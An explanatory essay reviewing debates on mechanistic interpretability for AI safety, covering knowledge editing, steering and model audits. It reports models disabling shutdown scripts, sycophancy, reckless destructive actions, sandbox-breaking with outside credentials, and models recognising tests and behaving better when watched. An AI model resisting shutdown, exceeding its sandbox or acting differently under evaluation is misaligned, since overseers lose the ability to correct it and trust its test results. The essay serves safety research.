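The ambitious view is that researchers should try to understand neural networks completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, considers this the most suitable approach for anyone who wants to guarantee that a model won't behave harmfully in the long term. Its supporters argue that researchers often can't tell the most important explanations apart from behaviour alone. For example, a model that is always honest may give the same answers on every test as one that is honest only when it suspects a test.

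Supporters also expect understanding to stay useful for longer. Someone who knows only that a safety measure has worked so far must wait for it to fail, but someone who knows why it works has a good chance of noticing beforehand that a new model will defeat it. Supporters cite the small circuits in weight-sparse transformers as a sign of progress, but admit that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise.

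One objection to complete explanations is that nobody could hold one in mind for a large model. Supporters can reply that a person only needs to work out the answer to one question at a time. But to be certain of that answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it, which backup heads and negative heads make difficult even in GPT-2 small.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up the ambitious goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how a given error would affect anyone using the features. They learned more from trying to use the features themselves. For instance, they had predicted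 that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't.

The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first, even if they ignore the network's internals. The task can be a test of understanding, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. The team warns that a badly chosen task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only recognises a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception.

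*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging methods by their scores will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods require more resources than simple ones, so only work that beats the simple methods will survive, whether or not it explains anything. A commenter on the DeepMind essay added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their theories around future applications. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do, though it admits this is hard to judge.

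Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. They argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might have to fit in a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, probably including the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

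Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. In 2021, researchers reported that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months analysing one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found did worse when the question format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracing each molecule.

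In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also argues that studying networks has already improved them. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

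But Potts concedes he can report no comparable success in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects these tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

The argument about length is convincing against a complete explanation that one person could understand. It is much weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can be short even if the rest of the model is complicated. Whether the exceptions that a short explanation leaves out matter depends on what the explanation is used for.

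### Changing one behaviour

To change one behaviour without side effects, an engineer needs to know which weights to change and what else those weights do. Researchers once hoped that finding where a model uses a fact would answer the first question. ROME, a method from 2022, replaces a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the model's representation of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that it no longer answers "Paris".
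2. Restore the original output of one MLP block at a time, and find the block that does most to bring "Paris" back. This form of activation patching is called causal tracing.
3. Change that block's output weights so that the model gives the new answer.

The change in the third step has a simple form:

new weights = old weights + u vᵀ

If k is the input to these weights, the edit adds u × (v · k) to the block's output. Suppose v · k is 1 for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and 0.3 for one about the Louvre. The edit then adds 30 per cent of the change meant only for the tower to the block's output on the Louvre prompt, which could make the model misplace the Louvre as well.

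Peter Hase and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that causal tracing doesn't indicate which layer to edit. They suggest this is because tracing finds where the model carries information while processing a prompt, whereas editing requires finding where a change in the weights best alters the model's output. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that researchers have located a fact correctly.

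The evidence since then is mixed. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Lee and others that reached the same conclusion about unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. *LACUNA* also points out that researchers seldom know where a model really stores anything, so checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. It therefore provides a testbed in which the location of the knowledge is known in advance. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) raises another problem, which is that later training can make a location out of date.

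Other studies have had more success by testing the weights as well as the activity. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined causal tracing with weight-transplant experiments in an effort to make models that process both images and text forget particular identities. It found that the layers it identified were important for removing the target knowledge selectively. Barez and colleagues describe another method, PISCES, which uses sparse autoencoder features to find and reverse the parts of MLP blocks that represent a concept. It reduced accuracy on the unwanted concept to near chance while preserving general abilities. However, the DeepMind team reports poor results from sparse autoencoders on unlearning, so using their features does not guarantee that unlearning will work.

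Editing a model well takes more than finding the right place to edit. The editing method ROME and its successor MEMIT considerably damaged models' general abilities. According to Barez and colleagues, the newer methods AlphaEdit and CrispEdit do much less harm because they take account of how the model represents knowledge in its activation space. Knowing which directions an edit should avoid can therefore help even when no circuit for the behaviour is known.

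Barez and colleagues report that prompting, a simpler method, often controls a model's behaviour better than changing its internals, although users may find ways round the prompt. They also consider steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activity as it runs, more effective at present than knowledge editing. However, steering vectors found on one set of examples often work less well on others.

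A narrow explanation can be enough for editing a network, but the edit needs broad testing because ablating one task's circuit can harm many other tasks. Ordinary tests can never cover every input. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) instead proved that some edits removed one skill and preserved another across continuous regions of possible inputs. The proofs cover only small networks and require an exact definition of the skill, which may not exist for a harm such as manipulation.

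### Diagnosing a known failure

Diagnosis usually requires less depth than editing. The explanation has to separate causes that call for different remedies, and it can often stop there.

The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. Its behavior could have reflected self-preservation or a misunderstanding.

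The team began by reading the model's written reasoning, because examining the internals of such a large model took a lot of resources. The model appeared to be confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This tested the explanation causally without access to the network's internals. But the explanation may not be very broad, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

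Potts gives the similar example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the sycophancy.

Internal evidence is more useful when a model's behaviour and written reasoning don't make the cause clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This affects the choice of remedy, because clearer rules might help a model that doesn't know an action is forbidden but would probably do less for one that does.

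Researchers would still need to suppress this activity and see whether the model acts differently before concluding that the awareness affects its behavior.

### Checking a model for unknown problems

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs much more breadth. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers, one participant argues that an explanation would need to recover about 99 per cent of a large model's performance on ordinary text.

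The reason is that basic grammar and common phrases account for most of a model's performance. Suppose the loss is 7.0 with the model ablated, 2.1 for an older model and 2.0 for a newer one. The older model then achieves

(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98 per cent

of the newer model's improvement. An explanation of the newer model could therefore recover 98 per cent and still omit everything the older model can't do. If the danger comes from new abilities, the explained part may be irrelevant to it.

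Another participant replies that the newer model's advantage may be concentrated in a few important places, which researchers could explain without reaching 99 per cent overall. The ablation may also account for some of the lost performance by putting the network into an unusual state. But the participant thinks that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature would require around 99.9 per cent.

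Current explanations fall far short of this. The participants estimate that code for strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of what induction heads contribute. For the copy suppression head, the share explained fell from 77 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent when the explanation also had to specify what makes the head attend to a token.

AI developers instead look for particular concepts inside a model and use what they find to interpret their other tests. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of its existing alignment tests, which was unexpectedly low. The model had become better at recognising tests, so the result was not good evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The researchers tried to suppress this recognition with steering. In general, a steering vector v comes from pairs of contrasting prompts:

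v = average of (activity on prompts with the concept − activity on prompts without it)

changed activity = original activity − αv

The model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time when the vector for evaluation awareness was subtracted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats this work as an example for the field to follow, and notes that sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

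The internal evidence in this case was narrow, because it concerned one concept, and fairly shallow, because it explained neither how Claude recognised a test nor how recognition changed its decisions. It still changed how Anthropic could interpret a whole set of behavioural results.

The 8 per cent is harder to interpret because the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour the researchers were looking for. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. One could check by subtracting the vector where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the model misbehaved more there too, subtracting the vector would be doing more than removing suspicion.

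A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 had a smaller effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that steering the model to suppress evaluation awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic suggested that the model might recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, suppressing that thought would also make it worse at recognising misuse by real users. The steering had less effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words.

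The assessment of Mythos 5 covered more concepts than the work on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of misbehaving and of being tested or graded, as well as negative reactions and reasons for stopping tasks early. It found that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Even a longer list of concepts can miss a problem that nobody thought to include.

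Sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts that researchers didn't choose in advance, but they may cover little of the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder that was trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and had features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

Internal evidence is also only part of Anthropic's case for releasing a model. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed has four supports:

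- experience with earlier models
- experiments that deliberately used bad training
- examination of the training that produced the current models
- the alignment assessment, the part of the system card that contains the internal analyses

According to the same report, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. Anthropic attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so here the models' behaviour made the company less confident.

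Evaluation awareness remains a problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November models suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. A model that suspects a test might behave better for that reason, so Anthropic needs to know how much of the improvement depends on suspicion.

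*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of another release, argues that the assessment underestimated evaluation awareness. Most of the automated evaluators also came from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. These criticisms are good reasons to want evidence from several independent methods, though they don't show that the model was unsafe.

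Simple methods are also a strong baseline for audits. Barez and colleagues report that current interpretability tools gave no clear advantage to AI agents investigating other models. The DeepMind team says one of the best ways to extract a model's secret knowledge was to start its answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is". Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers uncover a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. But the researchers also had the training data, which contained suspicious documents, so a good text search could find some of the evidence.

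For now, internal evidence seems much more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. Auditors can test a suspicious signal, but finding no signal may only mean that they looked in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues consider this kind of false confidence the most insidious risk of using interpretability for safety.

### Scientific understanding

A scientific explanation should hold beyond the model and prompts that suggested it. It also needs enough depth to make predictions that could fail, but it doesn't have to cover every exception from the start. For example, the simple account of induction heads helped researchers design better networks, though it omits most of what these heads do if the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is roughly right.

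The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, scientists might discover general principles and study them separately, without ever fully explaining a large model. An auditor would still have to worry about the rules of thumb.

Researchers disagree about which models to study. Supporters of the ambitious view want to explain small models thoroughly and use the patterns they find to study larger ones. The DeepMind team prefers current, capable models, because a result from GPT-2 small may be a quirk of that model. Barez and colleagues say that the ambitious approach still gets its results mainly from small, controlled settings and that it's unclear how well those results transfer.

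Both approaches are worthwhile if researchers test their conclusions outside the setting where they reached them. For instance, someone who thinks they know how models recognise tests should predict, before anyone runs the next model, which prompts it will identify as likely tests.
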